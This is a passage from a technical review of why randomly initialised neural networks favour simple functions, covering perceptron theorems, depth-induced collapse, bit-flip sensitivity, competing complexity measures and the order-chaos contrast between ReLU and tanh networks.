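Each extra gate therefore multiplies the number of attempts that guess-and-check sampling needs by about 8n. As with the narrow teacher, sampling finds a match for a rule with L gates after about (8n)^L attempts, so a training set on the order of L log n examples is enough to avoid overfitting. For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Berchenko estimates that the most complex learnable rule has on the order of 350,000 gates. That is optimistic if the rule has to be accurate. The same inequality allows only about 12,000 gates when the target is 90% agreement on new images, though that is still a complicated rule.

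Berchenko calls the argument from Kolmogorov complexity "non-constructive and abstract", and proposes separate mechanisms for wide and deep networks. In a very wide network, the sum over many random units makes the output a Gaussian process, which Berchenko regards as a simple function of the input. In a deep, narrow network, the output can stop depending on the input. For example, in a ReLU network without thresholds, a unit outputs zero for every input if all its incoming weights are negative. In a layer of three units, each with three incoming weights, this happens to all three with probability 1/512, and every later layer then outputs zero too. In a deep enough network, this almost certainly happens in some layer. The network then computes the constant function zero, which is as simple as possible, but a prior concentrated on that function would be useless for learning any other.

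### How the two explanations fit together

The coding bound limits P(f) from above and the redundancy count limits it from below, so they are compatible, but they measure simplicity differently. A narrow network is a short description, so any function with a narrow teacher also has low Kolmogorov complexity, provided the architecture is easy to describe. A function with low Kolmogorov complexity may not have a narrow teacher, because a short program can run for many more steps than a small network of fixed depth can carry out.

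In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) removes this obstacle by studying transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. With weights of fixed precision, the smallest total weight size needed to compute f grows in proportion to K(f)/log2 K(f). If the weights are −1, 0 or 1, this total is the number of nonzero weights. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight also carries information.

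This result concerns the smallest network for each function. Musat's partial results for increasingly large networks with independently drawn weights are negative. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost every network runs forever without producing any output. If that number grows without limit, networks with a small total weight become vanishingly rare. This need not rule out simplicity bias, since under the redundancy argument, spare weights can take any value as long as they have no effect. Musat leaves open whether random weights in this second case give a sensible prior over programs.

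## What has been proved about the functions that random networks favour?

The main theorems about ordinary random networks concern how unevenly a function divides the inputs between the two labels and how many input bits have to change before the label does. Both properties are cruder measures of simplicity than program length, but they follow from the statistics of random weights, so one can prove results about them without reasoning about programs.

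### Every number of ones is equally likely

Take a perceptron with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and no threshold term. Let t be the number of input strings, out of 2^n, that get the label 1. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that

P(t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1

The proof assumes only that the weight distribution stays the same when any weight changes sign, as it does for a bell curve centred on zero. In the two-input perceptron described earlier, t is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each.

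The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs second:

1. Fix the sizes. With probability one, no two subsets of them have the same sum. Let A be the set of inputs whose weights are positive.
2. Treat an input string as a set X, containing the bits that equal 1. The perceptron gives X the label 1 if the sizes in both X and A add up to more than the sizes in X but not in A.
3. Let Y be the set of bits that are in exactly one of X and A. Its sum is the sum of A, minus the part that X and A share, plus the part of X outside A. So X gets the label 1 exactly when Y has a smaller sum than A.
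4. As X runs through all 2^n strings, Y runs through all 2^n subsets once each. Therefore t is the number of subsets with a smaller sum than A.

Each sign pattern gives a different A, which has a different rank among the subset sums and so gives a different t. Since all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, all values of t are too. For example, suppose the weights have sizes 1, 2 and 4, so that the subset sums run from 0 to 7. With weights 1, −2 and 4, the positive ones add up to 5, and the perceptron assigns the label 1 to five of the eight strings.

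With seven inputs, a function chosen uniformly at random has a t between 53 and 75 about 96% of the time, compared with 18% for the perceptron.

Some functions are more likely than others because every value of t has the same total probability, 2^(−n), but the number of functions the perceptron can express varies with t. The average probability of a function with a given t is 2^(−n) divided by that number. With five inputs, "always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so its probability is 1/32. Five functions have t = 1, each with probability 1/160. Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions with t = 16, so their average probability is about 1/12,000.

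Functions with extreme t are also simple to write down. If only t strings get the label 1, an OR of t ANDs expresses the function with nt − 1 connectives. With seven inputs, the perceptron can express 58 functions with t = 0, 1, 2, 126 or 127, and each needs at most 13 connectives. Together they have 5/128 (3.9%) of the probability, although Mingard and colleagues extrapolate that this perceptron can express about 400 million functions. Like the redundancy argument, this proves that a bias exists.

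The theorem doesn't cover how probability is shared among functions with the same t. With five inputs, "copy the last bit" is very simple and perfectly balanced (t = 16). Its probability is about three times the average for t = 16 if the weights come from a uniform distribution, and about ten times if they come from a bell curve. The shape of the weight distribution therefore affects how probability is shared among functions with the same t, but not the distribution of t itself.

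The preference for unbalanced functions also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every string has an opposite, and the perceptron always gives the two strings different labels. Then t is always half of 2^n, and the preference disappears. Mingard and colleagues still found a bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity among these balanced functions. They regard this case as an accident of symmetry. Adding a random threshold term or a few ReLU layers restores the preference for unbalanced functions.

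### What extra layers do

Mingard and colleagues' second theorem covers deeper networks. It measures balance by the entropy of the labels. If p is the share of inputs with the label 1, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a function's labels is zero if the function is constant and highest when half the inputs get each label. A theorem describes how depth changes the expected entropy for infinitely wide ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, on any finite set of inputs. Without threshold terms, adding a hidden layer never raises the expected entropy, and it lowers it if at least one pair of inputs points in different directions. With random thresholds, the same result holds if their spread σ_b is above 1. For smaller spreads, the proof works only beyond a certain depth.

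The proof follows the correlation between the outputs for two inputs. If that correlation is ρ = cos θ, one more ReLU layer without thresholds changes it to

ρ' = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

which is always greater than ρ unless ρ is already 1. When jointly Gaussian outputs become more correlated, any group of them is more likely to share a sign. To connect this to entropy, let s_k be the probability that k inputs, picked at random with repeats allowed, all get the same label. Then

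H = 1 − Σ s_k / (k(k − 1)), summed over k = 2, 3, …

so when every s_k rises, the entropy falls. (The published lemma for this last step has the sign the wrong way round, but the theorem is unaffected.)

Two Gaussian outputs at an angle θ have different signs with probability θ/π, which makes it easy to calculate the effect for two inputs at right angles:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation of the outputs | Chance of the same label |
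|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 97% |

The formula also explains why the exception for inputs of −1 and 1 disappears. Opposite inputs start with a correlation of −1, but a single ReLU layer raises it to 0, and later layers raise it further, as in the table.

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, found this imbalance in practical networks when they ran untrained convolutional networks on the dog and cat pictures from CIFAR10. With ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, a network most often put all the pictures in one class. With tanh units and average pooling, the most common result was an even split. Their theory for random inputs explains the imbalance. For fixed weights, each output unit has its own average over the data, and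 if these averages differ enough, the network puts almost every input in one class. Depth amplifies this effect but doesn't create it. The imbalance isn't obviously helpful, because a network that puts nearly everything in one class can't be accurate on balanced data. In their experiments, accuracy improved more slowly during training when the initial imbalance was stronger.

### Very deep networks compute constants

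As the number of ReLU layers grows without limit, the correlation between every pair of inputs approaches 1, so the network gives every input the same label, which is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for Boolean functions, using a method from statistical physics that follows all 2^n input strings through the network at once. The result also holds if every layer uses the same random weights. In this limit, the bias is so strong that the prior is useless for learning, as in Berchenko's example of deep, narrow networks.

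How quickly this happens depends on the width. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how the angle θ between the network's internal representations of two inputs shrinks in networks without thresholds. For small angles and wide layers of n units, each layer lowers ln sin²θ by about

2θ/(3π) + 2/n

In an infinitely wide network, only the first term remains. It weakens as the angle shrinks, so after ℓ layers the angle is roughly 3π/ℓ. The second term does not weaken, and it makes the angle shrink exponentially. The two terms are equal when the depth is about equal to the width, so the infinite-width theory is reliable only for networks much wider than they are deep. The formula closely matched simulations of 5,000 networks with 256 units per layer. Jakub and Nica also briefly trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, and those with a smaller predicted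 angle tended to have lower test accuracy.

The collapse looks different across all possible inputs than on a fixed list. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks whose inputs are all the points on a sphere. As a ReLU network without thresholds gets deeper, its output approaches a constant on average, but its slopes do not approach zero. They interpret this as a nearly flat function with isolated spikes.

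Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for sufficiently smooth networks, each layer multiplies the expected size of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, by the same factor. For ReLU networks without thresholds the factor is exactly 1, so at any depth such a network has on average as much boundary as a single flat cut through the centre of the sphere. This is compatible with the collapse because the boundary can surround ever smaller regions. A finite set of inputs chosen in advance will almost certainly miss these regions, so a deep random ReLU network will almost certainly be constant on that set, though not necessarily on every input.

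### How many bits must change?

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved two theorems about how sensitive random networks are to their inputs. They treated a wide network with n inputs of −1 or 1 as a Gaussian process, and kept its depth fixed as n grew. Both theorems start from any given string:

- For ReLU networks, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away when n is large.
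- If one flips bits in random order, the average number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n.

With n = 1,000, the first formula gives 4.8 flips. A uniformly random function needs one flip, because at least one of the 1,000 neighbouring strings almost certainly has a different label. Random flipping takes about 330 flips for the network in simulations, and two for the uniformly random function.

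Both results follow from the kernel's behaviour on nearly identical inputs. Two n-bit strings that differ in h bits have outputs with a correlation of about 1 − 2hc/n, where c is a constant that depends on the architecture. For ReLU networks c is at most 1, and it equals 1 if there are no thresholds. If c = 1 and the outputs are scaled to have variance 1, they differ by a random amount with variance 4h/n, so a single flip changes the output by about 2/√n. With 1,000 bits this change is about 0.06, while the output itself is typically about 0.8 in size, so one flip rarely changes its sign.

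Random flips add up like the steps of a random walk, so after h flips the output has moved by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h is about n/4. This estimate is heuristic because the steps aren't independent. The proof measures progress by the fraction of bits flipped, so that the statistics of the walk no longer depend on n and its path has no jumps. Since the output starts away from zero, it takes a positive fraction of the bits, on average, to reach zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of that fraction.

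The nearest differently labelled string is much closer, because one can choose the most effective flips. Suppose the output at the starting string has size z. A particular string h flips away has the opposite label with a probability of roughly e^(−z²n/(8h)). When h is close to √n, there are roughly e^((h/2) ln n) such strings. Their product is the expected number of differently labelled strings at that distance. It stays close to zero until h reaches

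h = (z/2) √(n / ln n)

and then grows extremely fast. The average of z is √(2/π), which gives the formula in the first theorem. Strictly, the calculation proves only that closer strings almost certainly share the label. A large expected number beyond that distance could in principle come from a minority of networks.

The simulations suggest that it does not. De Palma and colleagues used ReLU networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and searched for the nearest input with a different label by repeatedly flipping the bit with the greatest effect. For strings of about 100 bits or more, the distances followed the predicted curve, with a constant of 0.405 compared with the theoretical 0.399. When bits were flipped at random, it took about 0.33n flips to change the label of an n-bit string. The theorem is much less informative for shorter strings. At 50 bits, an exhaustive search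 found that flipping a single bit could change the label of 45% of random strings. At seven bits, the formula gives a distance of less than one flip, so the theorem cannot explain the bias measured in the seven-bit network.

They also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even digits in black-and-white MNIST images of 784 pixels. For random strings, the average number of flips needed to change a trained network's classification stayed close to the 4.3 that the theorem predicts for untrained networks. The average was 10.5 for correctly classified test images and 2.3 for misclassified ones.

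These distances are large compared with a single flip but small compared with the whole input, since five flips are only 0.5% of 1,000 bits. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to continuous inputs and to networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections. With high probability, the smallest change that alters the label is at least about 1/√n of the size of the input, apart from logarithmic factors. This fraction shrinks as n grows, which is consistent with the fact that tiny, carefully chosen changes can fool image classifiers.

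The order in which depth and input length grow also matters. With activations other than ReLU, the constant in the distance formula can shrink exponentially with depth. *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (2026) proves an opposite result for a class of random binary classifiers whose depth grows somewhat faster than log log n. For typical weights, even a small random disturbance of a long input makes the new label nearly independent of the old one. Random thresholds do not remove this sensitivity within a wide range of depths.

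### Insensitive functions can still need long programs

Insensitivity does imply one kind of simplicity. Any function from n bits to the labels −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and the squared weights add up to one. By a standard theorem, if flipping each bit with probability ν changes the label with probability q, then parities of more than 1/ν bits have at most 3q of the total squared weight. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) applies this theorem to networks whose units communicate in pulses.

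The same theorem applies to De Palma and colleagues' wide ReLU networks. Flipping 1% of the input bits changes the label with probability at most about 6.4%, so on average at least 81% of the squared weight belongs to parities of 100 bits or fewer, however long the input is. For a uniformly random function of 1,000 bits, nearly all the squared weight belongs to parities of around 500 bits.

None of these results shows that random networks generally favour functions with short programs. Some functions with very short programs, such as the parity of all n bits, are rare because they are sensitive. Insensitive functions can also require very long programs. De Palma and colleagues write that all functions as insensitive as theirs have low Kolmogorov complexity, but this is true only relative to the maximum of about 2^n bits. One example is a function that is 1 on 2^950 randomly chosen strings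 of 1,000 bits and 0 on the rest. More than 99% of strings are over five bit flips from the nearest string where the function is 1, and a random sequence of flips will almost never reach one. Yet the shortest program for this function almost certainly has more than 2^950 bits.

The network's limited size rules out such functions far more effectively than insensitivity does. A network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights, so at 32 bits per weight, about 64 million bits are enough to describe any function it can compute. The narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues is closer to a result about description length, but it too covers only some of the functions with short programs.

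## Does the finding depend on how complexity is measured?

The experiments described so far mostly measure simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity, while the theorems use the balance of the labels or the effect of flipping bits. A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another, so the claim that random networks favour simple functions means little without a named measure. More generally, Sterkenburg points out that every computable method of prediction corresponds to some scheme for assigning description lengths, so every method favours simplicity by its own scheme. A finding of simplicity bias is therefore informative only if the measure is independent of the network.

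### Measures for Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against several measures for their seven-bit network. For a function of n bits, the measures are:

- Label entropy, defined as before but with logarithms to base 2, so that its highest value is 1. It depends only on how many inputs get each label, so shuffling the labels among the inputs leaves it unchanged.
- Average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the label, averaged over all 2^n inputs. It misses any regularity in where the changes occur.
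- Generalisation complexity, C1 + C2, which Franco and Anthony designed in 2004 to capture how hard a function is to learn. C1 is the share of input pairs one flip apart that have different labels, and C2 is the same share for pairs two flips apart. C1 equals average sensitivity divided by n.
- Critical sample ratio, the share of inputs at which at least one single-bit flip changes the label. An input with one such flip counts as much as an input with n of them.
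- Boolean expression length, the number of operations in a small OR of ANDs that computes the function. It misses short expressions that use other operations.
- Lempel-Ziv complexity, which treats the truth table as a string x of N = 2^n labels. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of them the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. With W for the number of words,

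K_LZ(x) = log2 N × [W(x) + W(x reversed)] / 2

except that the two constant strings get log2 N. The string 01101001, for example, splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1, which makes five words.

Four functions of three bits show how far the measures disagree. Parity is 1 when the input has an odd number of ones. The expression lengths count ANDs and ORs but not negations.

| | Constant 0 | AND of all three bits | First bit | Parity |
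|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 00000000 | 00000001 | 00001111 | 01101001 |
| Label entropy | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Generalisation complexity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expression length | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 15 |

"Copy the first bit" needs no operations, yet its entropy and critical sample ratio are as high as possible. Adding more bits doesn't fix this. On seven bits, copying a bit has a critical sample ratio of 1, slightly above the expected 0.992 for a uniformly random function. Generalisation complexity does improve with more bits. On seven bits, it is 0.43 for copying a bit and 1 for parity, but it is also about 1 for a random function, so it doesn't distinguish parity from a random function.

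How long an expression for parity must be depends on which operations are allowed. Seven-bit parity needs 447 connectives when written as an OR of ANDs, and no seven-bit function needs more terms in that form. If exclusive-or is allowed as an operation, six connectives are enough.

Functions can also differ in probability when all these measures rate them equally complex, as AND and OR do in the two-input perceptron. A random threshold term reduces this difference but does not remove it. A participant in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online discussion of this research, calculated probabilities of 1/48 for AND and 2/48 for OR when the weights and the threshold term are uniform over the same interval centred on zero. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the two functions are equally likely.

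### Lempel-Ziv complexity on short strings

Lempel-Ziv complexity is the main measure in the seven-bit experiments because it is guaranteed to approach the length of the best possible compression for long strings from a random source with stable statistics. That guarantee does not apply to strings of 128 labels, let alone eight. Three-bit parity scores 15, although its whole truth table fits in 8 bits. Its string splits into as many words as any string of that length can. A typical random string of 128 labels splits into about 20 words and scores roughly 140, again more than its own length. The measure is also coarse, since scores for 128 labels move in steps of 3.5.

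The score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list them in numerical order and expect the choice to make a negligible difference as long as the order is simple. This holds for Kolmogorov complexity on large enough inputs, because a short program can convert one simple order into another, but not for Lempel-Ziv complexity on seven-bit inputs. In numerical order, the truth table of seven-bit parity splits into 13 words and scores 91. Listing the inputs by their number of ones turns the table into eight alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, which splits into 7 words and scores 49.

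The Lempel-Ziv algorithm detects only repeated stretches, so it misses the regularity in the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained networks. Some of their target functions came from random networks and had the highest Lempel-Ziv complexity in the experiment, yet the trained networks still predicted them better than chance. On truly random targets, the networks did no better than chance. They suggest that the bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity, one that captures regularities in these targets that Lempel-Ziv misses.

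### How far the measures agree

Despite these differences, the main finding did not depend on which complexity measure was used. In a sample of 10^8 draws, the plots of probability against entropy, expression length, generalisation complexity and critical sample ratio all closely resembled the one for Lempel-Ziv complexity, and every frequent function had low complexity. The measures also correlated with each other across the sampled functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude in their 2025 study of the seven-bit system that there is "nothing fundamental" about the choice of Lempel-Ziv.

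This is good evidence that frequent functions are simple by several measures, but weaker evidence that the measures are interchangeable. The functions came from the network's own prior, so the comparison will leave out any function that is simple by one measure and complex by another if the network almost never computes it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose target functions with exactly as many ones as zeros, so that all had an entropy of 1, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 64 examples of each. The error still varied considerably, rising with both Lempel-Ziv complexity and generalisation complexity. Label balance alone therefore does not explain how error varies between functions. Because the two complexity measures rose together, the experiment does not show which of them matters.

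### Parity as a test case

A short program can compute parity, but random networks rarely do, because flipping any input bit changes parity's output. De Palma and colleagues conclude from their theorems on bit flips that the probability of a random ReLU network computing parity is exponentially small in n, the number of input bits.

The previous section's decomposition into parities also applies to the network's raw output and helps to explain this. With inputs of −1 and 1, the parity of any subset of the bits is their product, up to a sign. The weight of each product is the average, over all inputs, of the output times that product. If the output has the sign of parity everywhere, the weight of the full product equals the average absolute value of the output, and no other weight can be larger. A network can therefore compute parity only if the product of all n bits has at least as much weight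 as each of the other 2^n − 1 products. In a wide random ReLU network, most of the weight usually falls on products of few bits.

Average sensitivity measures the same thing with a single number. By a standard identity, it equals the average subset size in this decomposition of the labels, with each subset weighted by its squared coefficient, so it is the Boolean counterpart of average frequency. For seven bits, it is 7 for parity and 3.5, on average, for a uniformly random function. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with two hidden layers and no thresholds, the correlation formula for ReLU layers gives an expected value of about 1.4.

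Whether parity counts against the Lempel-Ziv results depends on the number of bits. At seven bits, its score of 91 is a large fraction of a random string's, and the simplicity bias bound with its default constants limits its probability to the order of 10^−20 or less, so its absence from ten billion draws would not count against the results. But parity's truth table has only 2n − 1 words for every n from 3 to 7. If that pattern continues, 20-bit parity would have 39 words, while a random table of the same length has more than 50,000. Parity would then be extremely simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity too, yet a random ReLU network still almost never computes it. De Palma and colleagues therefore say that functions with highly compressible truth tables are not always likely.

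### Short programs or smooth functions?

A participant in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* called it "extremely misleading" to say that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity fill more of weight space. Kolmogorov complexity accounts for every computable way to compress a function, whereas the experiments support only some of them. Mingard agreed that it is not the best measure here, and said the research discusses it because of the coding bound, which fits the data for several measures. Mingard also agreed that the evidence shows that functions with a large volume are simple, but not that simple functions have a large volume.

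A stronger objection is that the Gaussian process limit favours only one kind of simplicity, smoothness. For a fully connected network with inputs of −1 and 1, the kernel depends only on how many bits differ between two inputs. The probability density of a raw output therefore depends only on its total squared weight on subsets of each size, not on how that weight is divided among them.

For example, one function of 1,000 bits adds up the 999 products of neighbouring bits (the first times the second, the second times the third, and so on). Another adds up the products of 999 pairs chosen at random from all 499,500. A few lines of code compute the first sum, while a program for the second almost always needs more than 10,000 bits to list the pairs. Yet as network outputs, the two sums have exactly the same density under the prior. P(f) adds up this density over all outputs with the same signs,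 so the two lists of labels need not be equally likely. Still, nothing in the kernel distinguishes the regular pattern from the random one. This is consistent with the coding bound, which allows a function with a short program to be rare.

The identity function, which copies n input bits to n outputs, is another example. Mingard attributes to Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 perceptron paper, the observation that this function is very simple but has a small volume. It is also smooth, since each output depends on only one bit, so a smoothness measure alone would not identify it as unlikely. A program can copy a hundred bits with a loop barely longer than the code for copying one. In a network whose output units have independent weights, each unit must separately have weights that copy its bit. A two-input perceptron with no threshold term copies a particular bit with probability 1/8, so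 two such units copy both bits with probability 1/64.

Smooth functions tend to be easier to compress, which is probably why the two readings are hard to separate on seven bits. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues expected smoother functions to be simpler, but called smoothness a very rough measure of Kolmogorov complexity. A decisive experiment would compare functions that have the same weight at every subset size but programs of very different lengths. None of the comparisons above does this, so for now it is safer to say that the prior of a fully connected ReLU network favours functions that change little when a few input bits change. These functions are simple by most measures, but they include only some of the functions with short programs.

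Some architectures come closer to program length, but they match it only in how they rank functions, not in the probabilities they assign. In the looped transformers that Musat studied, the smallest total weight size m needed to compute a function f tracks K(f)/log2 K(f). Musat shows that making probability fall exponentially with m does not recover a prior over short programs, whatever the rate of decay. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so the number of functions with weight size m grows about as fast as m^m, and the probabilities add up to infinity.

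### Measures for continuous inputs

A list of labels on a finite set contains no information about which inputs are close together, and for photographs that information matters. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, therefore evaluated random networks with two continuous inputs on a regular grid of points and treated the outputs as a small grey-scale picture. With a(k) for the size of the component of frequency k, their first measure is the average frequency

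C = Σ k a(k) / Σ a(k)

The second measure replaces waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree, and frequency with degree. The third is the size of the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor builds from the outputs. The measures correlated closely across random networks. But networks with different activation functions produced visibly different patterns that none of the measures captured. Two priors with the same average complexity can therefore still favour different functions.

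Measuring complexity on a grid of inputs is impossible for real images, because a grid with ten points per dimension would need 10^3072 points for CIFAR10. Two newer measures instead evaluate the network along straight lines between pairs of images. The studies that used these measures applied them to trained networks, so their results concern the functions that training finds, not the prior over functions at random initialisation.

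Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text. They criticise an earlier measure that adds up how much a model's score changes along the line from one image to another. They object that it makes a simple function with large outputs look complex and a network that hardly responds to anything look simple. Their alternative splits each image into coarse, medium and fine detail, changes one component at a time, and divides the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio is meant to indicate a stronger simplicity bias.

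They then replaced the activation functions with progressively smoother ones, which should make the models simpler. In a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In the larger ResNet-101 version, the ratio rose overall from 0.57 to 1.34, with a dip in between. After further training, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images unlike the training data, while more complex models held up better against images altered to fool them directly.

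The ratio concerns frequencies in the image, which differ from frequencies in the function. A network whose output rose and fell many times as an image got brighter would compute a complicated function, but it would respond only to coarse content and so have a high ratio.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure the function itself. They record the network's output along the line between two data points, fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials with coefficients c_k, and define the effective degree as

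ED = Σ k |c_k|

averaged over many lines. A normalised version divides by Σ |c_k|. They also prove that looking only along lines preserves the ranking by degree when the functions are themselves polynomials: if the data points come from a continuous distribution, a random line almost surely keeps the full degree.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with 27 combinations of training settings, three times each. The effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a popular measure of how quickly the error rises when the weights are disturbed, predicted the gap less well. In CLIP models fine-tuned on blended pairs of ImageNet pictures, the effective degree still rose as the gap grew, but sharpness fell.

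These comparisons use whichever version of each measure correlated best, so the figures somewhat overstate how well every measure does. A correlation with the raw version of effective degree could also partly reflect the size of the network's outputs, because doubling the outputs doubles the raw effective degree without changing any labels.

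## Do all architectures favour simple functions?

Most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from ReLU networks. In tanh networks the bias weakens as the weights grow, and it can disappear almost completely if the network is also deep. This is because the bias depends on whether the random layers make a pair of inputs more or less alike.

### Order and chaos

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked this out for wide, fully connected networks. They drew each weight from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer below, and each threshold from one with variance σ_b². Let q be the average squared size of the signals entering a layer's units. With tanh units, q typically settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers. The correlation between the signals from two different inputs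 takes longer, about 20 layers, and where it settles depends on

χ = σ_w² E[φ'(√q* z)²]

Here φ' is the slope of the activation function, and E is the average over a standard normal variable z. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close signals by χ.

If χ is below 1, the ordered regime, nearby inputs converge, and a deep enough network gives every input nearly the same output. If χ is above 1, the chaotic regime, nearby inputs separate and their correlation settles below 1 however similar they were at the start. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through a network with large weights, the circle became a tangled curve. The total curvature of such a curve grows exponentially with depth. In the limit of infinite depth, a chaotic network's output is discontinuous everywhere, according to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*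 (2019).

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives an intuitive explanation. The same thresholds apply to every input, so large thresholds make the signals from different inputs more alike, while large random weights make them less correlated. Without thresholds, a tanh network becomes chaotic once σ_w exceeds 1. *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (2020) proves a similar division for one-dimensional convolutional networks with smooth activations.

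Very deep networks are hard to train in either regime. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value. In the ordered regime, the distance from that value shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers. This is about 10 layers for χ = 0.9, and the number grows without limit as χ approaches 1. Their networks learned MNIST and CIFAR10 only when they were not much deeper than this scale. This is a reason to initialise deep networks of this kind near the boundary between order and chaos, regardless of whether simple functions are desirable.

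ReLU networks have no such chaotic regime. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive signals and 0 for negative ones, so χ is σ_w²/2 whatever the size of the signals. If σ_w² is above 2, small differences grow, but without thresholds the signals grow by the same factor, so the differences don't grow relative to the signals. Tanh outputs can't exceed 1, so large weights stretch small differences while the signals stay the same size.

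The contrast is easy to calculate for two strings of seven bits, each −1 or 1, that differ in a single bit. Their correlation is 5/7. Wide ReLU networks without thresholds follow the correlation formula given earlier for added ReLU layers. For units that use erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, each layer without thresholds changes a correlation c to

c' = arcsin(sc) / arcsin(s), with s = 2q/(1 + 2q)

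If σ_w² = 4, q settles at about 2.5 and s at about 0.83.

| Hidden layers | Correlation in a ReLU network | Correlation in an erf network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

After 32 layers, flipping one bit has about a 6% chance of changing the label in the ReLU network and almost a 50% chance in the erf network.

### How much weight each degree gets

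Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, used the kernel to measure the bias directly. They split the output into products of input bits, as in the decomposition into parities described earlier. In an infinitely wide, fully connected network with inputs of −1 and 1, the coefficients of these products are independent Gaussian variables. Their variance μ_k depends only on the number k of bits in the product, called its degree. The values μ_k are the eigenvalues of the kernel. With n input bits there are C(n,k) products of degree k, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k bits from n, so degree k receives this share of the output's variance:

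C(n,k) μ_k / Σ C(n,i) μ_i, summed over i = 0, 1, …, n

They also repeated the seven-bit experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 draws per setting. With ReLU units, a single function made up more than 10% of the draws. With erf units, repeats became rarer as σ_w² rose, and at σ_w² = 4 no function appeared twice.

The table gives the shares for three of their settings, calculated from the kernels. The calculation for the 32-layer network assumes that the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly equal, as Yang and Salman report.

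| Degree | ReLU, 2 hidden layers, σ_w² = σ_b² = 2 | erf, 2 hidden layers, σ_w² = 4, no thresholds | erf, 32 layers, σ_w² = 4, no thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 77% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 19% | 55% |
| 4 to 7 | 0.2% | 4% | 34% |

Without thresholds, an erf network's output changes sign when every input bit changes sign, so the output has no even-degree terms. The 32-layer network has no other bias. Apart from this constraint, its raw outputs are white noise, and each of the 2^64 functions that satisfy the constraint is equally likely.

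The shallow erf network also produced no repeats in 10,000 draws, but it puts 77% of its variance on single bits, compared with 11% for white noise. Weighted sums of seven bits can express very many functions, so a network can be strongly biased towards them and still produce no repeats in a sample of this size. A flat rank curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simplicity bias.

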